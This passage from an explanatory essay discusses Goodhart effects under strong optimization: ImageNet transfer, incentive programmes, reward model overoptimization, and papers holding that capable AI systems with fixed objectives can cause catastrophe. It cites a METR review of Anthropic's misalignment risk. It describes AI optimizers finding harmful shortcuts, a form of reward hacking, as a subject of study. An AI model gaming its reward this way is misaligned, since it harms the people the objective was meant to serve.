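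But ImageNet was supposed to measure accuracy on new photographs of the same kind, so this was not an omitted quality. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested something closer to an omitted quality by adapting 19 ImageNet models to six practical tasks, such as identifying diseased leaves and detecting skin cancer. Among models with over 70% accuracy on ImageNet, an extra 10 points on ImageNet went with a gain of about half a point or less on four of the tasks. The gain was about 1 point for identifying animals in camera-trap photographs and 3 points for classifying images of proteins in cells.

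The four tasks still had room for improvement. In detecting eye disease, for example, better training methods and more data raised scores when newer ImageNet models did not. Earlier progress on ImageNet had helped computer vision much more broadly, so the benefits for these tasks seem to have faded without turning into harm.

### Duration, reward size and search power

Optimization can be stronger because an incentive lasts longer or offers a larger reward, or because the optimizer can search through more options. Evidence about one of these is a poor guide to the others.

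Suppose a harmful shortcut turns up once in every thousand things an optimizer tries. The chance of having found it is about 10% after 100 tries and over 99% after 5,000. A longer programme allows more tries, but a teacher or hospital manager may test only a few new approaches a year, while InstructGPT answered tens of thousands of prompts during reinforcement learning. Once someone has found the shortcut, a large reward can make it tempting, even in a programme's first year.

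Gains in unrewarded subjects lasted five years under the teacher bonuses in Andhra Pradesh, which is good evidence that such gains can persist, whereas the lower mortality under England's hospital bonuses had disappeared by 42 months. But the Indian trial never tested a very large bonus, and neither programme involved anything like the search power of an AI system.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that strong Goodhart effects are plausibly the default under strong optimization and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They therefore want a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. Their claim about the breaking point is too strong as a general rule, because Gao and colleagues' formula predicted results under much stronger optimization than they had used when choosing the formula. But they needed a gold reward model to make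 and check those predictions, and developers don't have one for everything they care about. The mathematical results also don't show that strong effects are the default, since the outcome depends on distribution tails and statistical dependence that researchers have rarely measured.

Search power matters most in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which considers an AI system with a fixed objective that rewards outcomes, whatever actions lead to them. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable system produces a catastrophe unless its objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. An incapable system is safe because it can't do much. For example, a coding agent that acted at random on an energy grid's software would struggle to get a change accepted. Marklund and colleagues also prove that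 limiting capabilities by the right amount can avoid catastrophe and produce valuable results.

Their theorem does not establish how close current systems are to that point. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, a reason that weakens as the models become more capable.
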